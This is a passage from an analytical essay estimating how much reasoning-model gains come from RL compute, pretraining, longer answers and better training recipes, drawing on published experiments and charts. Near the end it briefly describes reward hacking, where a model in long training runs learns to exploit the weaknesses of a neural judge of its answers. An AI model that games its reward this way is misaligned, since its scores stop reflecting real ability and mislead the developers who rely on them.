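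The largest number in the table for b = 0.25, the factor of 5.7 from a share of 0.01%, is also open to doubt because it assumes that every tenfold step brings the same gain. Shen and colleagues treat the straight line as the middle of an S-shaped curve, on which the earliest and last steps bring little. Only their smallest models trained for long enough to show the upper bend. For those models, the estimated ceiling ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles and was higher with better pretraining.

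The shares above are all for solving a puzzle at the first attempt, and the best split changes if the developer wants something else. When a model had sixteen attempts and needed only one success, RL helped the larger models very little, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

### Do language models behave in the same way?

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model, which they trained mostly on mathematical text. They applied RL at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Again, lower pretraining loss went with higher scores after RL, and longer pretraining went with faster improvement. This supports the link between the two stages, but they did not use it to work out how best to divide compute between them.

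The content of the pretraining data matters as well as the amount. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) also applied RL to a 1-billion-parameter model at different points in its pretraining. After only 4 billion of the planned 50 billion tokens, RL raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%. RL therefore looks less dependent on pretraining here than in chess, but the result was fragile. Some runs that started before 10 billion tokens did not improve at all, and the reported scores exclude them.

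RL improved this model less on harder, competition-style problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining data made the improvement from RL substantially larger. Using a model four times as big raised the score before RL but did not increase the improvement from RL. Bansal and colleagues trained every model until it stopped improving, so a developer can't use their results to decide how to split a limited budget. But the results show that a single quantity P is too crude. If a company improves its pretraining data and then runs the same RL as before, the benefit will appear in the RL stage, and an outsider could easily mistake it for the effect of more RL compute or a better RL algorithm.

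Scaling RL compute also requires a supply of tasks. For *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters. In one test, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the same 100,000 mathematics problems for up to 32 passes. Its accuracy peaked after 8 to 16 passes, and the compute spent on the remaining passes brought almost no improvement. The formula has no such ceiling, so it can hold only if the developer adds new tasks along with compute. Without extra pretraining on mathematics, RL could leave a model worse on some measures than supervised fine-tuning alone.

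### Does the best share keep rising?

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) describes all three stages with equations simple enough to solve for the best division of compute. In this theoretical model, pretraining receives the largest share, as it did in the chess experiment, but the best RL share rises with the budget only up to a point and then falls. The rising RL share in the chess experiment therefore may not mean that leading developers, with their huge budgets, should give RL far more than a quarter of their compute.

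Their explanation starts with the fact that RL rarely rewards a weak model. In their main setting, the model makes six yes-or-no decisions in a row and earns a reward only if all six are right. A model that guesses succeeds about once in 64 attempts, so it learns very slowly at first. A model that gets each decision right 80% of the time succeeds in about one attempt in four. Supervised fine-tuning gives feedback on every decision and can bring a model to that level with little compute, after which RL works much faster. In these equations, longer fine-tuning also raises the level that RL eventually reaches, so it is worth moving compute from RL to fine-tuning when total compute is large. Shen and colleagues could not have seen this because they kept the fine-tuning stage the same throughout.

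Patel and colleagues also found that the best RL share is larger when the worked examples contain more errors. The equations describe single-layer networks and leave out the cost of obtaining good examples, so they are better evidence that the best share could fall than that it does fall at any particular budget. No published experiment has measured the best share for leading language models or shown which way it is moving.

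## What does more reinforcement learning compute buy?

A developer can improve a reasoning model by running the same RL procedure for longer, or by finding a better procedure that uses no more compute. Researchers call the procedure a recipe, and it covers everything in RL training except the amount of compute: the algorithm, its settings, and the choice and mix of tasks. If scaling explains the gains, extra compute should raise a model's score substantially without a change in recipe, and a weak recipe with enough compute should come close to a strong one. Several groups have tested this on open models, but the public evidence for the leading models is little more than a few charts from OpenAI.

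### OpenAI's training curves

A later version of OpenAI's o1 chart of AIME accuracy against RL compute added a relative scale to the previously blank compute axis. Ord reads the chart as showing that accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% as RL compute grew a hundredfold, or 16 or 17 percentage points per tenfold increase. OpenAI's o3 launch chart uses another version of AIME and covers a ten-thousandfold increase in RL compute, with the first thousandfold from o1's training and the last tenfold from o3's. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over that range, or close to 16 points per tenfold increase.

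The o1 part of the curve is close to a fixed-recipe experiment because it follows one model through training, although OpenAI has not disclosed whether it changed the tasks or settings along the way. Some of the rise probably came from longer answers, since RL tends to make a model write more.

The o3 part is harder to interpret because OpenAI may have improved its RL methods between the two models, and Redwood Research guessed that o3 also started from a newer pretrained model. Even so, o3's points continue o1's line at roughly the same slope, and much better methods should have lifted them above it. But scores usually rise more slowly as they approach 100%, so o3 may have needed better methods or a better starting model just to stay on the line, and we can't tell from one chart whether it did.

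### How RL compares with longer thinking and with pretraining

In OpenAI's companion chart, using 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. Ord estimates that the same rise would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

Gains in score are easiest to compare using the odds of solving a problem. A model that scores 33% solves one problem for every two it fails, so its odds are 1:2. At 66% they are 2:1, a fourfold improvement. Going from 20% to 80% improves the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, which is sixteenfold, or two fourfold steps. If each step takes 100 times as much RL compute, the two together take 10,000 times as much. The same method applied to the o3 chart gives about 4,500 times as much. By either estimate, RL compute has to grow by nearly twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same gain.

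The inference slope has more support than the RL slope. Ord finds a similar inference slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another AIME test and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI, though he notes that some combinations of model and benchmark level off earlier. The RL slope is based on OpenAI's two charts and a comparison of o1 with o3, where ten times as much RL improved performance about as much as using three times as many tokens. Ord argues that other companies can't be getting much more from RL than OpenAI, because their models perform about as well. This is weak evidence, because a rival could reach the same score with less RL and a better pretrained model, or with more RL and a worse one.

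The two-input example above relied on a longer chain of estimates, in which a millionfold increase in RL compute yields roughly the same gain as one step between GPT generations. The table shows what supports each estimate.

| Link | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| RL compute for a rise from 20% to 80% on AIME | 10,000 times | Measured slope on OpenAI's charts, rounded |
| Inference compute for the same rise | 100 times | Measured on several models |
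| Pretraining compute between one GPT generation and the next | 100 times | Approximate history of GPT-1 to GPT-4 |
| Inference compute that matches 100 times more training compute | 1,000 times | Two estimates from before the first reasoning models |
| RL compute that matches one GPT generation | 1,000,000 times | A guess that combines the other rows |

The fourth link comes from Andy Jones, who worked with board games, and from Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI. Doubling its three orders of magnitude of inference compute to convert them into RL compute gives six, a millionfold increase. Ord calls the result an educated guess. A small error in either number has a large effect because the two are multiplied to give an exponent. If the fourth link were 2.5 orders of magnitude, and RL needed 1.8 times as many orders as inference instead of twice as many, the increase would be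 only about 30,000-fold. In the two-input example, the best RL share would then rise from 25% to about 31%.

The chain also assumes that exchange rates from different tasks can be combined, although the rate between RL and inference comes mostly from competition mathematics. That rate can hold only while adding either one still raises the score. If more RL raises the highest score a model can reach with unlimited thinking time, no amount of extra thinking can replace the added RL.

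Ord connects the shallow slope to the small amount of information that RL provides. An attempt thousands of tokens long may be marked only right or wrong, and he estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. But a constant disadvantage would only shift the curve to the right. The disadvantage would have to grow during training to make the slope shallower.

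Longer attempts could have this effect. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. If length increases in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps, and a gain that depends on the number of steps will look half as steep when plotted against compute. If this explanation is right, the slope depends partly on how the developer manages answer length, which is part of the recipe, so a better recipe could make it steeper.

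### More compute with the recipe fixed

Open models allow a cleaner test. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied one RL recipe to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and share a single design. They trained 63 models on about 50,000 mathematics problems and measured the fraction of 500 held-out problems that each model got wrong. This fraction, L, followed a power law in compute:

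log L = −k·log C + E

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes the same proportion of the remaining errors. With k = 0.1, for example, it removes about a fifth, so a model that failed on half of the problems would fail on 40%. Larger models had a higher k, but the advantage levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was initially ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one because a smaller model can train for more steps.

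Tan and colleagues also found that training repeatedly on a small set of problems worked nearly as well as training on new ones, so extra compute could bring gains without a larger set of problems. Experiments by Qi and colleagues showed that this has a limit.

A newer experiment allows a direct comparison with o1. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps on 48,000 mathematics problems. The fitted gain on the 2024 AIME was 13 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. In a second run, which added 5,000 programming problems, it was 22 points. On the 2025 AIME, the gains were 9 and 11 points respectively. OpenAI's gain of about 16 points falls within this range. A university group with a published recipe and an open model could thus match the rate of improvement on OpenAI's charts, which fits the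 view that the steepness of o1's curve did not depend on unusual secret methods.

The comparison has limits. Alibaba released Qwen3 in 2025, after reasoning models had become common, and its pretraining may have prepared it for RL better than OpenAI's starting model. The university runs also covered a much shorter range than OpenAI's charts.

### What a better recipe adds

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public comparison of training recipes. The work was done largely at Meta and used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. The largest run took 100,000 chip-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and on newer hardware. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held out for testing. At regular intervals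 during training, the researchers measured the model's average pass rate on the held-out problems over 16 attempts at each.

They described the pass rate R after an amount of RL compute C with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain. The exponent B sets how sharply the curve rises around that point. The formula applies to one model and one set of training problems.

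The best-performing recipe, ScaleRL, had fitted values of A = 0.61, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 chip-hours. After 8,000 chip-hours, (2,542 / 8,000)^1.92 is about 0.11, so the model has made 1 / 1.11, or 90%, of its possible gain. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of compute. Its last column assumes a starting score of 30% for illustration.

| RL compute in chip-hours | Share of possible gain | Pass rate from a 30% start |
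|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 29% | 39% |
| 2,542 | 50% | 46% |
| 8,000 | 90% | 58% |
| 16,000 | 97% | 60% |
| 160,000 | over 99.9% | 61% |

Increasing compute from 1,600 to 16,000 chip-hours brings about two thirds of what this recipe can achieve with this model and these problems. The next tenfold increase brings less than 3%. At that stage, a developer who wants a higher score has to raise A.

Khatri and colleagues tested which choices raise the ceiling on performance. The largest single effect came from numerical precision. Developers usually generate attempts with one program and update the model with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. RL is very sensitive to this difference. Computing the model's last layer at higher precision in both programs raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Changing the loss, the formula that turns scored attempts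 into updates to the model, also raised the ceiling considerably.

Other changes raised the ceiling but made progress slower at first. Using larger batches of attempts in each step raised the ceiling from 61% to 64.5%. Increasing the limit on answer length from 14,000 tokens to about 32,000 had the same effect on the ceiling but more than quadrupled C_mid. A developer who compared these options in short runs would have chosen the settings with the lower ceiling.

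Several well-known techniques mainly affected how fast the model improved, including ways of averaging the loss over attempts, ways of rescaling the rewards, and penalties for long answers. The way work was divided between chips also affected speed. Training is faster when some chips keep writing attempts while others update the model, because fewer of them sit idle. A developer could match a recipe that is only faster by running the old one for longer, but once the old recipe has levelled off, extra compute won't bring it up to the level of a recipe with a higher ceiling.

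The division between ceiling and speed is less clear than this suggests. A second set of experiments started with the complete ScaleRL recipe and reversed one choice at a time, using 16,000 chip-hours per run. Nearly all the ceilings stayed within 2 percentage points of one another, the variation expected between repeated runs. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger one. Going back to the older loss mainly reduced the speed, with B falling from 2.01 to 1.77. Apparently several of the improvements fix overlapping problems, so any one of them matters much less when the others are in place. We therefore can't credit an idea with a fixed number of points without saying what else was in the recipe.

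ScaleRL had a higher ceiling than four earlier recipes, modelled on the published methods of DeepSeek, the DAPO algorithm, Mistral's Magistral and MiniMax-M1. The DeepSeek-style run became unstable after about 6,000 chip-hours, as more of its answers exceeded the length limit. Khatri and colleagues rebuilt all four recipes on their own model and problems, where recipes tuned for other models may do worse, but they gave larger batches to two of the recipes, which should have helped.

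ScaleRL consists almost entirely of methods that other groups had already published, including MiniMax's loss and precision fix. Its contribution was to find out which methods keep working in long runs, and this took at least three times as much compute as the largest run. A better recipe can therefore come partly from compute spent on experiments.

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the algorithm. After 200 training steps, Cheng and colleagues' mathematics-only model scored 33% on the 2024 AIME, up from 14%. The model trained for the same number of steps on both mathematics and programming problems scored 46%, although the programming problems added only about a tenth to the training set. The comparison is based on one run of each kind, and the two runs may have used different numbers of chip-hours.

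### How far the curves extrapolate

If scores followed a log-linear curve, where every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, the mathematics-only model in that comparison would have needed about ten times as much compute to reach 46%. On the fitted S-curve, no amount of extra compute would have been enough, because the model's ceiling was 36%.

Cheng and colleagues fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps, then tested them by continuing to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics-only model stayed closer to the straight line. The scores of the model trained on both kinds of problem levelled off, and the S-curve predicted them better on AIME and several other tests. Predictions up to step 350 were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming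 and planning.

They also offer a mathematical explanation for the similarity. In a simplified model of RL, where training mainly changes how often the language model picks each of the strategies it already has, both curves approximate the same process over a short range. A good fit over that range therefore doesn't show what happens later. Some of the fitted ceilings were plainly uninformative, such as one of 100% for a standard set of mathematics problems, and Cheng and colleagues warn against treating the fitted ceilings as real limits.

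The ScaleRL runs were long enough to show a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of the largest run and accurately predicted the second 50,000. This test was easier than it sounds because, by the fitted values, the model had made 93% of its possible gain by the halfway point, leaving at most about 3 percentage points to predict. The comparison with a power law is stronger evidence. When fitted to the same data, a power law implied a ceiling of 100%, which fell to 74% when the researchers left out more of the early training. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times, roughly where the model ended up.

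The longest extrapolation in either study, on a larger model, was from 16,000 to 45,000 chip-hours, a little less than threefold. OpenAI's increase from o1 to o3 was tenfold, and Ord's conversion covers a factor of a million. No open experiment supports a forecast over that range, whichever curve it uses.

### How much of the gain compute alone can reproduce

The two comparisons above give a rough estimate of how much of the gain compute could bring without a better recipe. In the ScaleRL experiments, the baseline recipe had an estimated ceiling of 52% before the precision fix, and the finished recipe had an estimated ceiling of 61%. From a starting score of 30%, unlimited compute with the baseline recipe would bring 22 of the 31 points that the finished recipe can reach, or 71%. That share is 78% for a starting score of 20% and 57% for a starting score of 40%.

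The AIME results of Cheng and colleagues point to a similar range. At the same number of steps, the mathematics-only run achieved 59% of the mixed run's gain. Doubling its compute would raise that share to about 71% if its scores kept rising along the fitted line.

Compute alone therefore reproduces between three fifths and four fifths of a typical gain in these experiments, and the rest requires a better recipe. This is a loose estimate from two comparisons, one of which uses assumed starting scores. The ceiling of 52% comes from fairly short runs. Both comparisons begin after the discovery that RL on checkable problems works, so they leave out the value of that discovery.

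Better recipes may contribute more than the remaining fifth to two fifths, because some of the gain needs both a good recipe and compute. A good recipe brings little without compute. Even ScaleRL had made less than a third of its possible gain after 1,600 chip-hours.

The leading models may not follow this pattern, as their scores seem to respond to RL compute over a much wider range. Fitting the ScaleRL formula to the o1 chart, with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, gives a B of about 0.3, against 1.92 for ScaleRL. An open run can achieve most of its possible gain within one or two orders of magnitude of compute, whereas OpenAI's curve was still rising after four. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta has also reported a log-linear rise in training scores for its 2026 model Muse Spark.

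One likely reason is the supply of tasks. The ScaleRL experiments reused the same problems, and the model stopped improving once it had learned what it could from them. A large developer can keep adding harder problems and new kinds of task. This should make scores level off later and at a higher point, so a chart of scores against compute looks smooth even though the developer kept changing the training recipe. Part of the apparent effect of compute would then be due to the work of building new tasks.

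Developers also change the pretrained model. When Khatri and colleagues applied ScaleRL to Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, the ceiling was 71%, and Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Results also depended on pretraining in the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues. If OpenAI did build o3 on a better pretrained model than o1's, some of the improvement on its chart came from pretraining, and the chart overstates the effect of the extra RL compute.

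## How much of the gain came from longer answers?

Inference compute, like RL compute, started small, and it grew as answers became longer. With its longest reasoning, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, wrote answers about 30 times as long as its predecessor's.

In the o1-to-o3 illustration above, ten times as much RL added only about 9% to the cost of training, but making every answer ten times as long makes answering about ten times as expensive. Ord points out in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that major companies were already starting to use more compute for serving customers than for training. Longer answers were a second neglected input that developers scaled up, but unlike the extra RL, they raised costs substantially.

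### How large was the whole gain?

In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the whole gain and then tried to divide it into parts. They asked how many times more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to score as well as o1, a factor researchers call the compute-equivalent gain.

Ho and Berg first collected benchmark scores and pretraining compute for one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve f:

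score = f(pretraining compute)

They then read off the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute of the ordinary model from which the developer had probably built the reasoning model:

gain = f⁻¹(score of the reasoning model) / compute of the ordinary model

For example, if GPT-4o used 10 units of compute and the curve reached o1's score at 90 units, the gain would be a factor of 9. The result on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, was roughly this. The other benchmarks were MATH level 5, which consists of high-school competition problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of AIME. Across models and benchmarks, the estimated gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

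Ho and Berg describe this as a very large algorithmic improvement, because reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the models' training compute. But their method measures only the size of the gain, so the factor of 10 includes whatever came from more RL compute, longer answers and new ideas.

They also had several doubts about the estimate. They had too few data points to fit a curve for the Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok models. They weren't sure which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on, especially for o3, and some models may have seen the benchmark questions in training. The curve may also be too steep, because newer models in a family benefit from better pretraining methods as well as more compute. If so, it reaches o1's score too early, which makes the gain look smaller than it was.

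The gain also varied by task. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks where it could compare such pairs. For example, reasoning models were hardly better than ordinary ones at working out where someone took a photograph.

### An even split for Claude

Ho and Berg used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking, because the same trained model can answer with "extended thinking" on or off. They compared it with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that Anthropic had made the newer model by adding reasoning training to the older one. This is plausible because Anthropic had called Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking an "upgraded version" of its predecessor, but that description doesn't prove it.

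The improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off showed the contribution of training, and the further improvement from turning thinking on showed the contribution of longer answers. The two were roughly equal. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so if a tenfold gain is split evenly, each contributes a factor of about 3.2 (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10).

Ho and Berg acknowledged a weakness in this split. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied the length by another 10 to 20. So some of the gain they credited to training also came with longer answers.

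### The same data at equal answer length

Ord used the same data to correct for this, plotting each model's score against the average number of tokens in its answers, with the token count on a logarithmic axis. The points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay close to a straight line, so each doubling of length added about the same number of percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lay slightly below the line.

At equal answer length, the gain from training is the vertical distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to the line. The rest of the improvement comes from moving along the line to longer answers.

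| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On this reading, most of the gain came from longer answers. The Mock AIME figure is the least reliable because scores there start near zero, where a straight-line trend can't continue for long. Ord also tried S-shaped curves and still found that reasoning training contributed substantially less than longer answers. If Anthropic had also improved the underlying model before the reasoning training, that training would have contributed even less.

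### Why the two analyses disagree

The two methods differ mainly in how they treat Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off. In Ord's figures for MATH level 5, answers 30 times as long add 28 points, or about 19 points per tenfold increase in length. At that rate, answers two to three times as long add 6 to 9 points. With the 6 points from training at equal length, the model with thinking off should score 12 to 15 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is 34% to 44% of the total gain. Ho and Berg's method counts all of this as training, while Ord's counts only the 6 points, or 18% of the total gain.

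Ho and Berg also split the gain in different units from Ord. They use multiples of pretraining compute, and he uses percentage points. The same number of points can correspond to very different amounts of compute at different places on an S-shaped curve, so their shares wouldn't match exactly even if both analyses treated length the same way.

Ord's correction is sound, because a model with its thinking mode off can still reason in the text of its answer. *ReasonLab* (2026), an evaluation of prompting techniques on multiple-choice questions, illustrates the problem in newer models. The gain from switching reasoning on was six times as large for GPT-5.4 as for Claude Sonnet 4. One possible explanation is that some models already do much of their reasoning in an ordinary answer, so switching reasoning on changes less for them.

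### Longer answers need the training

Ord's calculation measures what training adds when answers are short. It does not show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have achieved most of the improvement just by writing longer answers, and Ord does not claim that it does.

In 2024, Epoch AI tested whether generating more tokens helps a model without that training, The Decoder reported. Researchers let GPT-4o generate up to a million tokens on GPQA questions, either by repeatedly revising its answer or by writing many answers and choosing the most common one. Accuracy rose slightly but stayed far below that of o1-preview. The researchers extrapolated that GPT-4o would still trail by more than 10 percentage points even with $1,000 of output tokens. They suspected that better RL and search methods explained the difference, though better training data could also have contributed.

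Suppose that longer answers alone would have raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on MATH level 5 by 5 points. This number is invented, but a small gain is consistent with the GPT-4o test. If we add length first and training second, we credit length with 5 of the 34 points and training with 29, or 85%. In Ord's order, training comes first and we credit it with only 6 points, or 18%. The shares differ because 23 of the 34 points appear only when the model has both the training and the longer answers, and we credit those points to whichever we add second. The next section considers how to divide such a joint gain.

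### Comparisons with equal token budgets

When researchers give two models the same number of tokens to isolate the effect of training, the result depends a lot on how they enforce the limit.

*The Coupling Tax* (2026) compared the thinking and non-thinking modes of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems. With a limit of 256 tokens, the model solved 87.5% with thinking off and only 18.0% with it on. The limit cut off nearly all the thinking answers, and the few that finished were all correct. The two modes scored the same at a limit of 2,048 tokens. A low score under a tight limit is therefore mostly due to cut-off answers, and is little evidence of how well the model reasons.

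On harder problems, long reasoning overtakes short answers once the token limit is high enough. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. They made it skip its reasoning by inserting a statement that it had already finished thinking. On problems from the 2023 AMC, an American mathematics competition, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it when each answer was limited to 700 tokens. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking gave better results on a single attempt. Without thinking, the trained model also did much better than an ordinary Qwen model of the same design on AIME and programming problems. This suggests that the training helped even without a separate thinking stage, although the researchers did not hold answer length equal in that comparison.

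*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) compared R1 with V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, using the same total number of tokens for each. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct, and a model that wrote shorter answers could make more attempts with its tokens. The reasoning and ordinary versions performed about equally on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but the reasoning versions did better on AIME 2024 and led by more on AIME 2025. The widening gap might be due to harder problems or to the models having seen fewer of the newer questions in training.

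Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, which gets harder with each added disk, to avoid questions the models might have seen. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, while the reasoning versions did better on medium ones at the same number of tokens. Both failed completely on the hardest puzzles.

Differences in answer length may explain why these results appear to contradict Ord's table, where training at equal length brought the smallest gain on Mock AIME. Ord held answers to the length that Claude 3.5 Sonnet normally wrote, while Shojaee and colleagues allowed up to 64,000 tokens. A hard competition problem may need many steps, so training can help much more in a long answer than in a short one. The gain from training at equal length therefore depends on the length the researcher chooses.

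Two features of the experiment make the effect of training look smaller. Counting any correct attempt favours many short answers, because it leaves out the work of picking the right one, which someone still has to do in ordinary use. Ho and Berg also note that DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, so comparing it with R1 doesn't fully isolate the effect of training.

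### From one reasoning model to the next

Ord's figures cover only the first step, from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. He considered it more important to find out what happens between generations of reasoning models, but said outsiders lacked the data. A new release may have better pretraining as well as more RL.

Some evidence suggests later gains did not come simply from longer answers. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, OpenAI's o3-mini at its medium setting was more accurate than o1-mini without writing longer chains of thought. Its high setting was slightly more accurate still, but used many more tokens, even on problems the medium setting could already solve.

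The broadest recent comparison is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper tested three generations each of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All the models had the same prompts and tools, with token limits of 5 million to 30 million per attempt. The paper also included earlier results on cybersecurity tasks from an overlapping group of models. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks analysed task by task. On five of the six, they also succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve.

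The newer models used fewer tokens per solved task on four benchmarks. That number didn't clearly change on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, or Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. So the models had improved in ways that a larger token limit alone can't explain. But the limit didn't fix how many tokens they used, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of better pretraining.

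Long answers still mattered a great deal on some tasks. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million increased FrontierMath scores by about 12 percentage points on average, although this is based on only 12 problems. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, raising the limit from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, without letting them write any reasoning before the answer. GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes. The question length at which models reach that success rate had doubled about once a year since 2019. Models have become better at reasoning without writing anything down, but this trend began long before reasoning models. In Epoch AI's view,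 RL does not seem to drive this kind of improvement.

### Does the extra cost last?

If gains come mostly from longer answers, users might have to keep paying for the extra length. Replying to Ord on this point in February 2026, Epoch AI agreed that RL's gains come largely from longer reasoning, and that new, harder tasks often need more steps. But it estimated that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

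OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for a similar score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, or about fivefold at an annual rate. Developers can train models to reason more concisely and train small models to imitate larger ones. Better chips and software reduce the cost of each token.

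Epoch AI thinks the decline may slow, because very small models may never become generally capable. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the decline, since models trained to imitate others tend to do especially well on them. Epoch AI was sceptical of Ord's comparison between RL and inference scaling, because there is little public data on RL scaling.

Ord's shares describe one pair of models at one time, and the share due to length can fall as developers improve their training. In April 2025, reaching 27% on FrontierMath took very long answers. By December, a better model could reach that score with about a ninth of the tokens, so the result depended much more on the model than it had in April.

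Another objection is that longer tasks use more compute. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes counting a gain as inference scaling only if the AI's cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same work. If a model uses ten times as many tokens on a job that takes a person ten times as long, its relative cost hasn't changed. This is a good reason not to credit every gain on longer tasks to inference scaling, but it applies less to Ord's table, where both Claude models attempted the same problems and the newer one used up to 30 times as many tokens.

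Companies can also use long answers as training material. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord distinguishes between inference compute that improves answers for customers and inference compute that a laboratory uses as part of training. When a laboratory uses it for training, it can generate a long solution once and have later models learn from it. Microsoft and Nvidia did this when they trained their models on solutions from o3-mini and R1. Part of an apparent gain from longer answers in one model can then become a gain from training in the next. Answering may still take a lot of compute, however, because a model that learns from long solutions tends to write long ones itself.

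## How should the gain be divided between new ideas and more compute?

To divide the gain, we need to know which ideas were new when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI has published little about how it made o1, so the fullest record is DeepSeek's account of R1. DeepSeek trained R1 after o1 came out, so it already knew that reasoning training could work. Its account describes the method, but we can't tell from it how hard the method was to find.

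### What was new in the method

The basic algorithm was not new. PPO, which developers widely used for RL on language models, dates from 2017. It trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict from an unfinished answer how well the whole answer will score. As *DeepSeek-R1* explains, this is difficult for long reasoning because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. DeepSeek used GRPO, a simpler algorithm from 2024 that does without the second network. The model answers each question several times (16 for R1), and the algorithm compares each answer with the others:

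advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

DeepSeek's own comparison is evidence against GRPO being the idea behind R1. On mathematics problems, with a much smaller model than R1, PPO, an algorithm from 2017, did considerably worse than GRPO when one of its settings was at the usual default of 0.95, but nearly as well when the researchers raised it to 1.0. GRPO saved compute and tuning, but PPO could apparently have come close to its results, at least on that model.

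Other choices helped the model write long answers. PPO usually applies a penalty at every token for drifting from the starting model, which can discourage length. DeepSeek applied the penalty differently and updated the copy of the model used to measure drift every 400 steps, so the model could move far from where it began. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length to about 66,000 tokens, and both scores and answer lengths jumped.

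DeepSeek used fixed rules to score answers to reasoning problems. It avoided neural networks trained to judge answers because, in long training runs, the model being trained learns to exploit their weaknesses, a failure known as reward hacking. Fixed rules require answers that can be checked automatically, so the training mix included 26,000 mathematics problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems and a large set of programming tasks, but no mathematical proofs, which are hard to check this way.

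None of these choices is a great discovery on its own. The case for crediting new ideas is that the choices worked in combination and that somebody showed they did. After o1, a company could invest in reasoning training knowing that the approach had succeeded at least once. A comparison of algorithms can't measure the value of that knowledge.

### Did the method have to wait for stronger models?

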